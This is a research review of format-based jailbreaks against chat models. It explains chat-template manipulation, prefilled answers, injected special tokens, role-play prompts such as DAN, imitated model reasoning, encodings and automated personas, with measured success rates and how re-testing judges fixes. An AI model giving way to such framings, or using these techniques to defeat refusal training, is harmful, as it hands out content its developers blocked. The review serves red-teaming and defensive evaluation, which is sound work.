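# Durability of Format-Based Jailbreaks Across Successive Rounds of Red-Teaming

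## What a chat model reads and what a format-based jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input or setting that makes a language model help with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A format-based jailbreak keeps the content of the request but changes the role markers around it, the opening of the answer, the kind of document that contains the request, or the way its letters are encoded. Role framing, a related technique, gives the user or the model an identity that makes compliance seem appropriate. Developers and outside testers look for such attacks by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

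When a tester finds a format that gets harmful requests past a model's refusals, it can be hard to tell whether the developer's next version has fixed the problem. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026, *Security Stress Test*) of FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request they sent directly. They then tried a jailbreak that imitates a developer's test mode, which someone had shared on social media for the older DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on 100% of the requests, so a tester who sent only direct requests would have missed the vulnerability.

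### From messages to one text

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model processes a single sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and symbols) and predicts what comes next. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the software to run them, explains how the messages become that sequence. Developers take a base model, which continues any text, and train it further on conversations laid out in a fixed pattern called the chat template. Software then applies the same pattern whenever someone sends a message.

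OpenAI (2025), in its guide to the format of gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, gives the example of a user asking what 2 + 2 is and the assistant answering that it is 4. The text starts with a marker that begins a message, followed by the word "user", a marker that separates this heading from the content, the question, and a marker that ends the message. The software then adds another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model generates everything after that. It first writes a line of reasoning, labelled as analysis, which notes that this is simple arithmetic. It then writes the answer in a message labelled as final, and a last marker ends the generation. OpenAI advises developers to show users only the final part, because it did not train the reasoning stage to the same safety standard.

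The markers are special tokens, which are reserved symbols with their own entries in the model's vocabulary. They let the model tell speakers apart in what is otherwise one run of text. In the gpt-oss format, the role names also determine which instructions take priority when they conflict. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Other models use different markers. Hugging Face shows two models with the same base model but quite different templates, and warns that using the wrong markers would drastically worsen their performance.

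Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a prompt with a single user message as a formula:

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

The sign ⊕ joins pieces of text. The tokens b and e begin and end a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the labels for user and assistant, and m is what the user typed. The answer starts directly after r₂. Someone at an ordinary chat window controls only m, but someone who runs the software can also change b, e and the role labels, or put text after r₂. Jiang and colleagues built their attacks on the fact that developers train the model to follow the template, but users don't have to follow it, and many models do not check whether the incoming text does.

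### What refusal training teaches

In refusal training, developers teach the model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models to judge the apparent intent of a request and then either comply fully or refuse outright. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, answered the request written in neutral engineering language and refused the one whose wording hinted at bad intent.

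Grammar alone can have a similar effect. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how sentence form affects safety training, found that refusal in the models it examined depended partly on whether a request was phrased as a command. It located an internal feature that encodes this cue. Amplifying the feature made the models refuse harmful requests that were not commands, and suppressing it reduced their refusals of harmful commands. The study attributes this dependence to safety training that is short compared with pretraining and covers too few sentence forms. Adding more varied forms to the training data substantially reduced the effect.

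OpenAI has since moved towards scoring the answer instead of the request. In safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe and OpenAI used for GPT-5, the reward for an answer is r = h · s, where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, each between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer gets no reward, however innocent the request looked, so the request's format ought to matter less. But Yuan and colleagues' main evaluation used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's production data, which makes it better evidence about ambiguous requests than about deliberate jailbreaks.

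### Prefills, and who controls what

A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's answer, in the position after r₂, for the model to continue. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, put it in terms of probabilities. Normally the model draws its first token from P(· | x), the distribution of possible next tokens given the prompt x. If an attacker fixes the first k tokens of the answer, the first token the model chooses for itself is

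yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ)

where ŷ₁…ŷₖ are the attacker's words. Every later token then depends on an opening the model did not choose.

Prefills have ordinary uses. A programmer who wants an answer in the data format JSON can begin it with an opening brace, and the model will continue in that format. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once recommended the technique in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* for skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent. A prefill becomes an attack when it implies that the model has already agreed to a harmful request, because refusal training acts mostly on the first words of an answer.

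Whether anyone can do this depends on who runs the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and the provider decides which parts of the prompt a customer may fill in. The provider can also add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, and can change any of these controls at any time. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the interface rejects prefilled answers for models from Claude 4.6 onward but still accepts them for older models.

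An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and the person running it controls all the text the model reads. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially disable any filter that ships with the model, no central provider can monitor them, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside testers found it excessively flattering, but it has no comparable way to withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

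The two categories overlap because developers of open-weight models often host them as well. All three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro went through DeepSeek's own interface, and one of them was a prefill. DeepSeek could disable prefilling for its customers, but every downloaded copy would remain just as vulnerable. Anyone who claims a vulnerability is fixed therefore has to specify the kind of access as well as the model version.

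### Which attacks count as format-based

*SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak as a transformation T applied to a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse. The model receives T(P) and returns a response R. A judge (a person or another model) uses P, rather than T(P), to decide whether R fulfils the intent of the original request.

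Rewording a request can soften it until it is no longer harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) found that 93.8% of translations and 91.9% of paraphrases of harmful prompts kept their intent, but only 82.4% of indirect phrasings did. Some of the indirect phrasings had turned into abstract questions, and a model that answers one of those has not necessarily been jailbroken. The same study found that rewording also made models refuse comparable shares of harmless prompts, so a change in behaviour after rewording is not by itself evidence of a safety flaw.

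Xu and colleagues leave prefills out of their survey because they want to study weaknesses in the model's own behaviour. That scope is too narrow for testing open-weight models, so the table below includes every part of the text that an attacker may be able to change.

| Kind | What changes | Access needed | Harmless illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template manipulation | Role markers and other special tokens | The raw text the model reads: always available with a downloaded model, seldom with a hosted one | Sending "What is 2 + 2?" with no role markers |
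| Prefill | The opening of the answer | The start of the assistant's message: always available with a downloaded model, with a hosted one only if the provider allows it | Starting a weather report with a brace to get JSON |
| Role framing | The identity or authority of the user or the model | The user's message, sometimes the system message | Asking for a pancake recipe in a pirate's voice |
| Document formats | The type of text that contains the request | The user's message | Asking for the missing step in a cookbook chapter |
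| Encodings | The script, cipher or language of the request | The user's message | Asking for the capital of France in Morse code |

Other classifications group attacks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families and separates impersonation and fiction from privilege escalation, whereas the table puts them together under role framing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sorts single-message attacks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. It assigns each attack only to its dominant mechanism, a rule that would be useful in any scheme. If testers classify the same attack differently from one year to the next, their figures will make it look as if one vulnerability has been fixed and another has appeared when nothing has changed.

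Three well-known kinds of attack are not format-based jailbreaks and are included only for comparison. An optimised suffix is a string, often gibberish, that an algorithm finds by trying many candidates, guided by the model's internal signals or outputs. In a long adaptive conversation, the attacker steers the model over many turns and adjusts to each reply. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and Casper and colleagues note that enough of it can undo any model's safeguards.

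*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), another FAR.AI project, similarly distinguishes static from dynamic attacks. A dynamic attack searches repeatedly against the live target and adapts to the results, while a static attack does not, even if it ends with a fixed follow-up message. The difference matters for durability because a tester can rerun a static attack word for word on the next version of a model. A dynamic attack produces new text for every target, so its success on the next version is weak evidence that a particular vulnerability survived.

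### Rounds, success rates and verdicts

A red-teaming round is a limited period of adversarial testing of a fixed model version, followed by fixes or a new release. In July 2026, for example, Timm and colleagues tested four hosted models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts, across five domains of severe harm.

The usual measure of such a round is the attack success rate (ASR), which in its simplest form is

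ASR = (number of harmful responses ÷ number of queries) × 100%

A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on what the testers count. Struppek and colleagues tested 179 harmful requests with 23 kinds of prefill and calculated the rate in two ways. The first used only the kind of prefill that worked on the most requests, and its rate ranged from 74% to over 90% on five of the six large recent models they compared. The second counted an attack on a request as successful if any of the 23 kinds worked, and that rate approached 100% for nearly all the models. Both figures are valid, but a developer who compared the second from last year with the first from this year would report an improvement that had not happened. The choice of requests, attempts and judge can distort a comparison in the same way.

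Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one harm domain. This threshold identifies attacks that someone could reuse on most requests of the same kind. It loses some detail, because an attack whose ASR drops from 80% to 70% is no longer counted even though it is still quite usable.

A later round can reach one of three verdicts about a hole that an earlier one found:

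- **Closed:** the original attack fails on the new version, fresh variants that keep its mechanism fail too, and neighbouring routes are no more open than before.
- **Still open:** the original attack or a variant of it continues to get substantive help.
- **Moved:** the mechanism no longer works where testers found it, but the same requests now get through by a route that was blocked before, such as another packaging or another part of the input.

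The old jailbreak still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and one successful repeat was enough to show that the vulnerability remained. A failed repeat would have been much weaker evidence that it had been fixed. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to do worse than new ones, because providers patch the copies that circulate widely, so they take the mechanism from public sources and build a new attack around it.

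Verdicts can also differ between domains. Timm and colleagues used expert-built attacks and found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on xAI's Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. These results support a verdict of "closed" for biology, at least against this collection of attacks, and "still open" for the rest. The totals per domain do not establish that anything moved, because they do not identify which attacks stopped working and which started. A tester would need records of individual attacks from both rounds to determine that. The following sections cover understanding the attack, setting a baseline, fixing the weakness, and re-testing, in that order.

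## How chat templates and prefilled answers get past refusal training

Each token of a model's answer depends on the request and on every token before it, so for a request x the probability of a whole answer y₁…yₙ is a product:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

An attacker who prefills the first k tokens of an answer removes the first k factors from the product of token probabilities, so the model generates only from token k+1 onward. The prefilled tokens appear where the model's own output would be, and nothing in the text marks them as someone else's.

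Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse pancake recipes (the numbers here are invented). When a user asks for one, the model opens with a refusal with probability 0.98 and with an agreement with probability 0.02. After a refusal it still gives the recipe 1% of the time, and after an agreement it does so 95% of the time. A user who simply asks gets a recipe with probability

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0288

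Now the user begins the model's answer with five tokens that agree to the request. The model samples the sixth token from a distribution in which a refusal has a probability of only 0.05, so the user gets the recipe 95% of the time. The model and the request haven't changed, but the developer's training acted mainly on the first token, which the user now supplies.

A user who can't prefill the answer could instead repeat the request until the model agrees. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one recipe is 1 − (1 − 0.0288)⁵⁰, or about 77%. This is one reason a success rate means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts.

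### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested whether real models behave like the pancake example. They call alignment shallow if safety training changes a base model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answers. They used 330 harmful requests to compare the chat versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base models. Both chat models began more than 96% of their answers with one or two stock refusal phrases.

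The researchers then took harmful answers to the same requests and moved through them token by token. At each position they gave both versions the same text so far and compared their predictions for the next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) · log(P(v) / Q(v))

Here P is the chat model's distribution, Q is the base model's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical. In the pancake example, suppose the base model would refuse with probability 0.10 at the first token and 0.02 after the forced opening. The divergence is then about 2.2 at the first token and about 0.02 at the sixth. Qi and colleagues also found a much larger divergence over the first few tokens than over later ones in both real models.

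As more opening tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

The reverse experiment worked too. The Llama-2 base model, which has no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Forcing it to begin with an apology and a statement that it could not help reduced the rate to 2.1%. The same change reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply, so a developer can make it look safe by changing only how its answers begin.

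Developers' training methods allow this shortcut, although they did not intend it. People who write training examples rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses halfway. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it generates itself, so once nearly all of them begin with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports the same bias in the training data, where the refusal wording consistently falls within the first few tokens of a safe response.

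However, a model can have a low rate of harmful answers simply because it refuses harmless requests too, and Qi and colleagues' base-model experiment used only harmful requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested short openings on both kinds. An apologetic opening made a base model refuse both, including a harmless question about stopping a Python process. Another opening, found during a search for cues that trigger reasoning, moved the base model towards the more selective refusals of its trained versions. The first words of an answer can therefore affect how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as how often it refuses.

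The models in the 2024 measurements are old and small. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues instead of measuring it again. It did measure a model trained with a new method to assess the request before answering, and found that the divergence was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. Shallowness therefore depends on how developers train a model, so a tester can't assume that a new model has it to the same degree.

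The shallow alignment account describes a model's outputs, but a model can carry information that its outputs do not reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's internal state at those positions. A simple classifier could use that state to separate harmful from harmless answers, and the separation improved as the answers got longer. Shallow alignment does not explain why this information does not stop the model from continuing, or why a marker from the chat template makes it so easy to detect. It also does not cover attacks that leave the first word of the answer up to the model.

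### Prefill attacks from 2023 to 2026

In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) trace prefill attacks back to Vega and colleagues, who presented them in 2023 as "priming attacks" on open-source models. Some researchers then combined prefills with an automated search and jailbroke the whole Claude family. Others used prefills that opened with safe content and shifted towards the harmful part. By 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine had run their large comparison of prefill attacks across many families of open-weight models.

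Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tested how much a prefill's exact wording matters. They tried the standard agreeing prefill and two simple variants, one with different punctuation and one reworded as a title, on 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, up to 38 percentage points higher than with the standard prefill alone. When one prefill fails in testing, a slightly different version may therefore still work.

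Shallow alignment predicts that prefills will work, but not that their success rates will range from 22% to 99% among models of similar size. Some of the variation may come from the content of the prefill. Qi and colleagues used the beginnings of real harmful answers as prefills, which push a model further than a bare agreement does.

### Changing the template around the request

Jiang and colleagues' *ChatBug* study, from 2024, treated the whole chat template as something an attacker could change. In the notation introduced earlier, a normal prompt is b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂, where m is the user's message and the other symbols are markers and role labels. Jiang and colleagues studied two classes of attack. In a format mismatch attack, the attacker leaves m alone and alters or omits the rest:

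x′ = b′ ⊕ r₁′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r₂′

In a message overflow attack, the attacker keeps the template and adds a short text s in the space reserved for the answer:

x′ = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ ⊕ s

Message overflow is a prefill under another name. Format mismatch is different because the model still chooses every word of its answer.

The researchers tested eight models with the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a common benchmark. They scored the answers first by searching for stock refusal phrases and then with Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies content as safe or harmful. The table gives the Llama Guard 2 rates for the four open-weight models.

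| Model | Direct request | All markers removed | Markers from OpenAI's ChatML template | Fixed agreeing prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% | 83.8% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% | 84.2% |

Llama-3 complied with none of the direct requests when the chat template markers were present and with half of them when the markers were removed. But it still refused when the researchers used another developer's markers, and Mistral refused more often with those than with its own. Jiang and colleagues conclude that refusal training transfers between templates. For those two models, whether the text looks like a conversation seems to matter more than whether it contains the exact tokens from training. Vicuna did not follow this pattern.

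The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. With all markers removed, the attack's success rate on Vicuna was 90.6% by phrase matching and 40.4% by Llama Guard 2. A model without its template often rambles or repeats itself, and phrase matching counts this as a success because it contains no refusal.

The attacks could also be used on hosted models, within the limits of their interfaces. GPT-3.5 had an older interface that accepted raw text, and removing the model's chat markers there succeeded 76.9% of the time. Gemini and the Claude models had no such interface, so the researchers could only use prefills. A prefill tailored to the request worked much better than a fixed one on Claude 2.1 (83.1% against 8.5%) but worse on Claude 3 Opus (11.0% against 24.2%). Retesting only the tailored prefill on the newer model would have shown a 72-point fall and overstated the improvement.

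Users' freedom to ignore the template accounts for the attacker's opportunity, but it says little about what happens inside the model.

Leaving out the chat markers still prevented refusals in a much newer model. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) gave 75 biology prompts to Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a small model from Google. The model refused none of them without the proper chat format and 65 with it. Those 65 include harmless prompts, so the format seems to have made the model reluctant to discuss biology in general. The audit also found that the model refused nothing when the testers limited its answers to 80 tokens. A refusal count can therefore depend on the length limit as well as the template.

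### Special tokens in hosted services

Someone who types into a hosted chatbot controls only the message. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that Poe and HuggingChat, two sites that host models from several developers, passed special tokens in that message through to the model. A user could therefore write a message containing a part that the model would process as the beginning of its own answer.

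The service adds its own markers around everything the user types, which breaks up the false answer. Zhu and colleagues added a component to compensate for this. Two other components target filters.

They first tested four open-weight models on their own server with no filters. The 440 requests and the automatic judge came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 44 topics. The average success rate was 62.0%, compared with 28.0% for direct requests, and ranged from 45.2% on Qwen-2.5 to 87.3% on Llama-3.3. *ChatBug*'s two attacks succeeded about as often as direct requests, averaging 25.6% for format mismatch and 29.0% for message overflow.

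Message overflow failed for Zhu and colleagues because they had less access than Jiang and colleagues, so that figure isn't evidence that newer models had fixed the older weakness. Jiang and colleagues had placed the false opening directly in the answer, while Zhu and colleagues placed it inside the user's message, where the added markers disrupted it. The format mismatch figure may reflect a real change in the models, since Zhu and colleagues suggest that advanced models have had more training on their own format.

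In further tests, replacing each special token with a random ordinary token lowered the average success rate to 28.6%, about the same as for direct requests. Ordinary tokens with internal representations similar to those of the special tokens worked nearly as well as the originals, so the effect does not depend on the reserved symbols themselves.

On seven live services, the average was 59.8%, compared with 22.3% for direct requests. Llama-3.1-405B on Poe had the largest gap, at 94.1% against 13.6%. The seven included GPT-4.1 (55.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (59.1%), whose special tokens are not public. For these two, the researchers used the developers' APIs, which accept a list of messages with role labels. They labelled their own text as the assistant's, and the provider's software added the correct special tokens.

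These rates cover requests that vary widely in harm. SORRY-Bench includes requests to draft a lease or promote a religion, which many models answer even without a jailbreak, and this helps explain the high rate for direct requests. The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers checked 50 *MetaBreak* verdicts by hand, 16% of the supposed successes and 20% of the supposed failures were wrong. Such errors are far too small to explain the gap between 62% and 28%, but they could explain a difference of a few points between two model versions.

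### Small changes to the template

Removing a template altogether is a crude attack that damages the answers. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched for smaller changes that get past refusals without making the model less capable. They divided the template into five elements: the system message, earlier turns, the role labels, the markers between messages, and the cue that starts the answer. A program changed one or more of these, tried the new template on harmful requests and general-knowledge questions, and built on the versions that did well on both.

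The researchers ran 100 rounds on each of twelve open-weight models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. Direct requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on eleven of them. Each model's best single template succeeded 90.5% of the time on average, and the average was 98.2% when a request counted as answered if any of the five best templates worked. On the six models for which the researchers reported the effect on general knowledge, the best template lowered accuracy by at most 2.75 points, whereas removing the template from Llama-3-8B lowered it by 30 points.

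They also allowed one kind of change at a time on Llama-2-7B, which is known for refusing firmly.

| Element changed | Success rate of the best template |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Role labels | 27.3% |
| System message | 28.8% |
| Markers between messages | 55.2% |
| Cue that starts the answer | 55.6% |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | 60.4% |
| Any combination | 95.6% |

Only the role labels and markers are formatting in the narrow sense. The changed system messages told the model to ignore its rules, the changed cues were mostly prefills, and the earlier turns were invented conversations. The overall figure of 98.2% therefore combines several weaknesses, and fixing one of them might barely lower it. The method is also a dynamic attack, so a tester checking whether a developer has fixed a particular weakness should save the successful templates and re-run those.

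Shen and colleagues repeated the *ChatBug* attacks on six models, providing a partial check on the earlier results. Removing all the markers worked on 67.1% of requests for Llama-3-8B, close to the 65.4% that Jiang and colleagues had found by phrase matching. For Qwen2.5-7B, it worked on only 5.8%. Along with the *MetaBreak* results, this suggests that sensitivity to missing markers varies so much between models that a result for one is a poor guide to another.

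Shen and colleagues imitated an altered template inside the user's message to attack five commercial models whose templates users cannot change. They report success rates of 80% to 100%.

### Where the refusal decision forms

Jiang, Zhu and Shen and their colleagues all studied models without examining their internal states. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the text the refusal decision forms. They studied six open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families and concentrated on the markers between the end of the request and the start of the answer, which they call the template region (e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂ in the notation above). These markers are the same for every request, but once the model has processed them, its internal state there contains a summary of what the user asked.

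They first examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier positions. When a request was harmful, the models shifted attention from the request towards the template region. In one part of Llama-3-8B, attention moved from a noun in the request to the word "assistant" in the template.

Leong and colleagues also tested what causes a refusal, which attention alone does not show. They ran models on harmful requests and replaced the internal states at chosen positions with states saved from harmless requests. Replacing the states in the template region moved the models strongly towards compliance, even when only a few components were changed. Replacing the states for the request itself had little effect in most of the models. When the template-region replacement continued throughout the answer, the success rate was comparable to those of three established jailbreaks,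 and sometimes higher, with no change to the wording of the request.

This helps explain two of the results that shallow alignment does not. If a model's evidence of harm collects at the template's markers, deleting them removes the place where the decision to refuse normally forms, and the model may comply without any forced opening. It also fits the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that adding a fresh assistant marker deep inside an answer brings out the signal of harm. But Leong and colleagues did not test missing or altered templates, so the link to format mismatch is an inference. That inference also has to account for the models in *ChatBug* that kept refusing with another developer's markers, perhaps because any tokens that separate a question from an answer can serve the same function.

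### Style as a cue to who is speaking

The markers are also supposed to tell a model who wrote each part of the text. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely more on how the text sounds than on the markers. They built role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal state to estimate which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in the markers for five roles, including user, assistant and reasoning, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

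They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. With the correct markers, the probes assigned the model's reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% when the researchers removed every marker, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user markers, which should have made all of it count as user text. Across four models and 200 real conversations, the probes assigned text written in the style of a user to the user role with a probability of 76% to 88%, even when its markers labeled it as tool output.

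An attacker can exploit this by adding text to a request that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that it should comply. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Direct requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time. The imitation reasoning succeeded more than 80% of the time on the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models. Absurd arguments, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument apparently did not matter.

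The researchers then had another model rewrite each piece of false reasoning to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Across 626 attempts with both versions, the attack worked 9% of the time where the probes measured the least resemblance to the model's own reasoning, and 90% of the time where they measured the most. Rewriting may have changed more than the style, but the large drop and the steady rise together are strong evidence that style has a causal role.

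In *MetaBreak*, by contrast, the attack lost its effect without the special tokens. This may be because the two attacks gave the models different cues. Imitation reasoning is long and has a distinctive voice, whereas the false answers in *MetaBreak* began with a few common words that anyone might have written, so the special tokens may have been the only sign that the text came from the assistant. No one appears to have tested this explanation directly, and the two studies used different models.

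The role probes have only been used on open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the evidence for GPT-5 comes only from its behaviour. But Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist such attacks mostly because they have memorised known patterns, and that this protection will fail when the wording is new. If they are right, a model that blocks an older imitation of its reasoning could still be vulnerable to one in a new style. Such an attack needs no special tokens, so a filter that strips them would not catch it.

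## How role framing and document formats get past refusal training

Unlike most prefills and template changes, role framing and document formats work through the user's message, so anyone with a chat window can try them.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that such attacks exploit two failures of safety training, which they call competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. In the first, an attacker writes a prompt that sets the model's training to refuse harmful requests against its training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions. The second arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a format where it never learned to refuse.

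### What each failure predicts

Take the model from the earlier example, whose developer trained it to refuse pancake recipes. Suppose its chance of refusing depends on two quantities (all the numbers are invented):

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(h − s))

The strength of the trained push to refuse is s, and the combined strength of all pushes to comply is h. For a direct request, s = 6 and h = 2, and the model refuses 98% of the time.

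In a case of competing objectives, a user asks the model to play a ship's cook who answers every question in character. The instructions raise h to 7, and the refusal rate falls to 27%. Mismatched generalisation occurs when another user asks for the recipe in Morse code, which the model learned to read in pretraining but never saw in its refusal training. For that request, s is 0 while h is still 2, and the refusal rate is 12%.

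The developer can fix both weaknesses, but the Morse code fix should last longer. Training on the ship's cook might raise s to 9 for that prompt and bring refusals back to 88%, but a more insistent character with h = 10 would reduce them to 27% again. Training on Morse code raises s to 6 for every Morse request, and that fix should last until a later model learns to read another code that the refusal training does not cover.

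Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not solve either problem. They point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 was based. In simplified form, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(z)]

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. The second term penalises the model π for drifting away from its earlier version π₀, and the third rewards it for predicting ordinary pretraining text z. Safety affects only the reward, so training always trades it off against the other terms, whatever the model's size. For mismatched generalisation, scale may even make things worse, because a more capable model understands more formats.

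To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 attack methods on 32 harmful requests from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got an on-topic answer.

| Attack | Failure it exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | None | 3% | 0% |
| Most popular role-play prompt | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
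| Rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | Mismatched generalisation | 38% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64, a text encoding | Mismatched generalisation | 34% | 38% |
| Many unrelated requests in a row | Mismatched generalisation | 44% | 47% |

Two further comparisons support the explanations more directly. When the researchers reversed the wording rules to encourage apologies, GPT-4 answered none of the requests. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, mostly because it could not read them. GPT-4 could read them and was more vulnerable, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

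Still, Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data or internal states, and they describe their evidence as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two failures as a prominent hypothesis and the real causes as insufficiently understood. It can also be hard to tell which failure an attack exploits. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies requests presented as research or education under competing objectives because they appeal to the model's helpfulness. But a model might also comply because its refusal training included few such requests, in which case adding more examples would be a lasting fix.

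### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known role-play jailbreak tells the model to play DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character with no rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped those with similar wording into families. The original DAN and its close variants circulated for 276 days, from 8 January to 11 October 2023. Another family, which told the model it was in a developer mode, circulated for 280 days.

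The researchers also ran 55 prompts from the eleven largest families on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, because a prompt can stay in circulation after it stops working. They used 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policies restricted.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Question alone | Average over the prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
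| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The values in the first column are high because the topics included legal and financial advice, which the model often gave. By November, the model was far less likely to answer a question inside one of the old prompts than the same question alone. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the request came inside a prompt that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves.

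That safeguard depended on wording. When the researchers added typos to 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Three unmodified prompts from smaller families still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Anthropic seems to have made a similar repair earlier that year. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that it had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. The model answered no harmful requests under three of the four popular role-play prompts they tried, and 9% under the fourth. It also refused a harmless control request inside a role-play prompt. But it answered each of the 32 harmful requests under at least one other method.

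### Automated personas

A tester who writes characters by hand can try only a few. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write them instead. For each of 43 kinds of harm, GPT-4 produced an instruction, five characters who would plausibly go along with it, and three prompts per character. Collecting the resulting 45 answers per kind of harm cost less than $3 and took under ten minutes.

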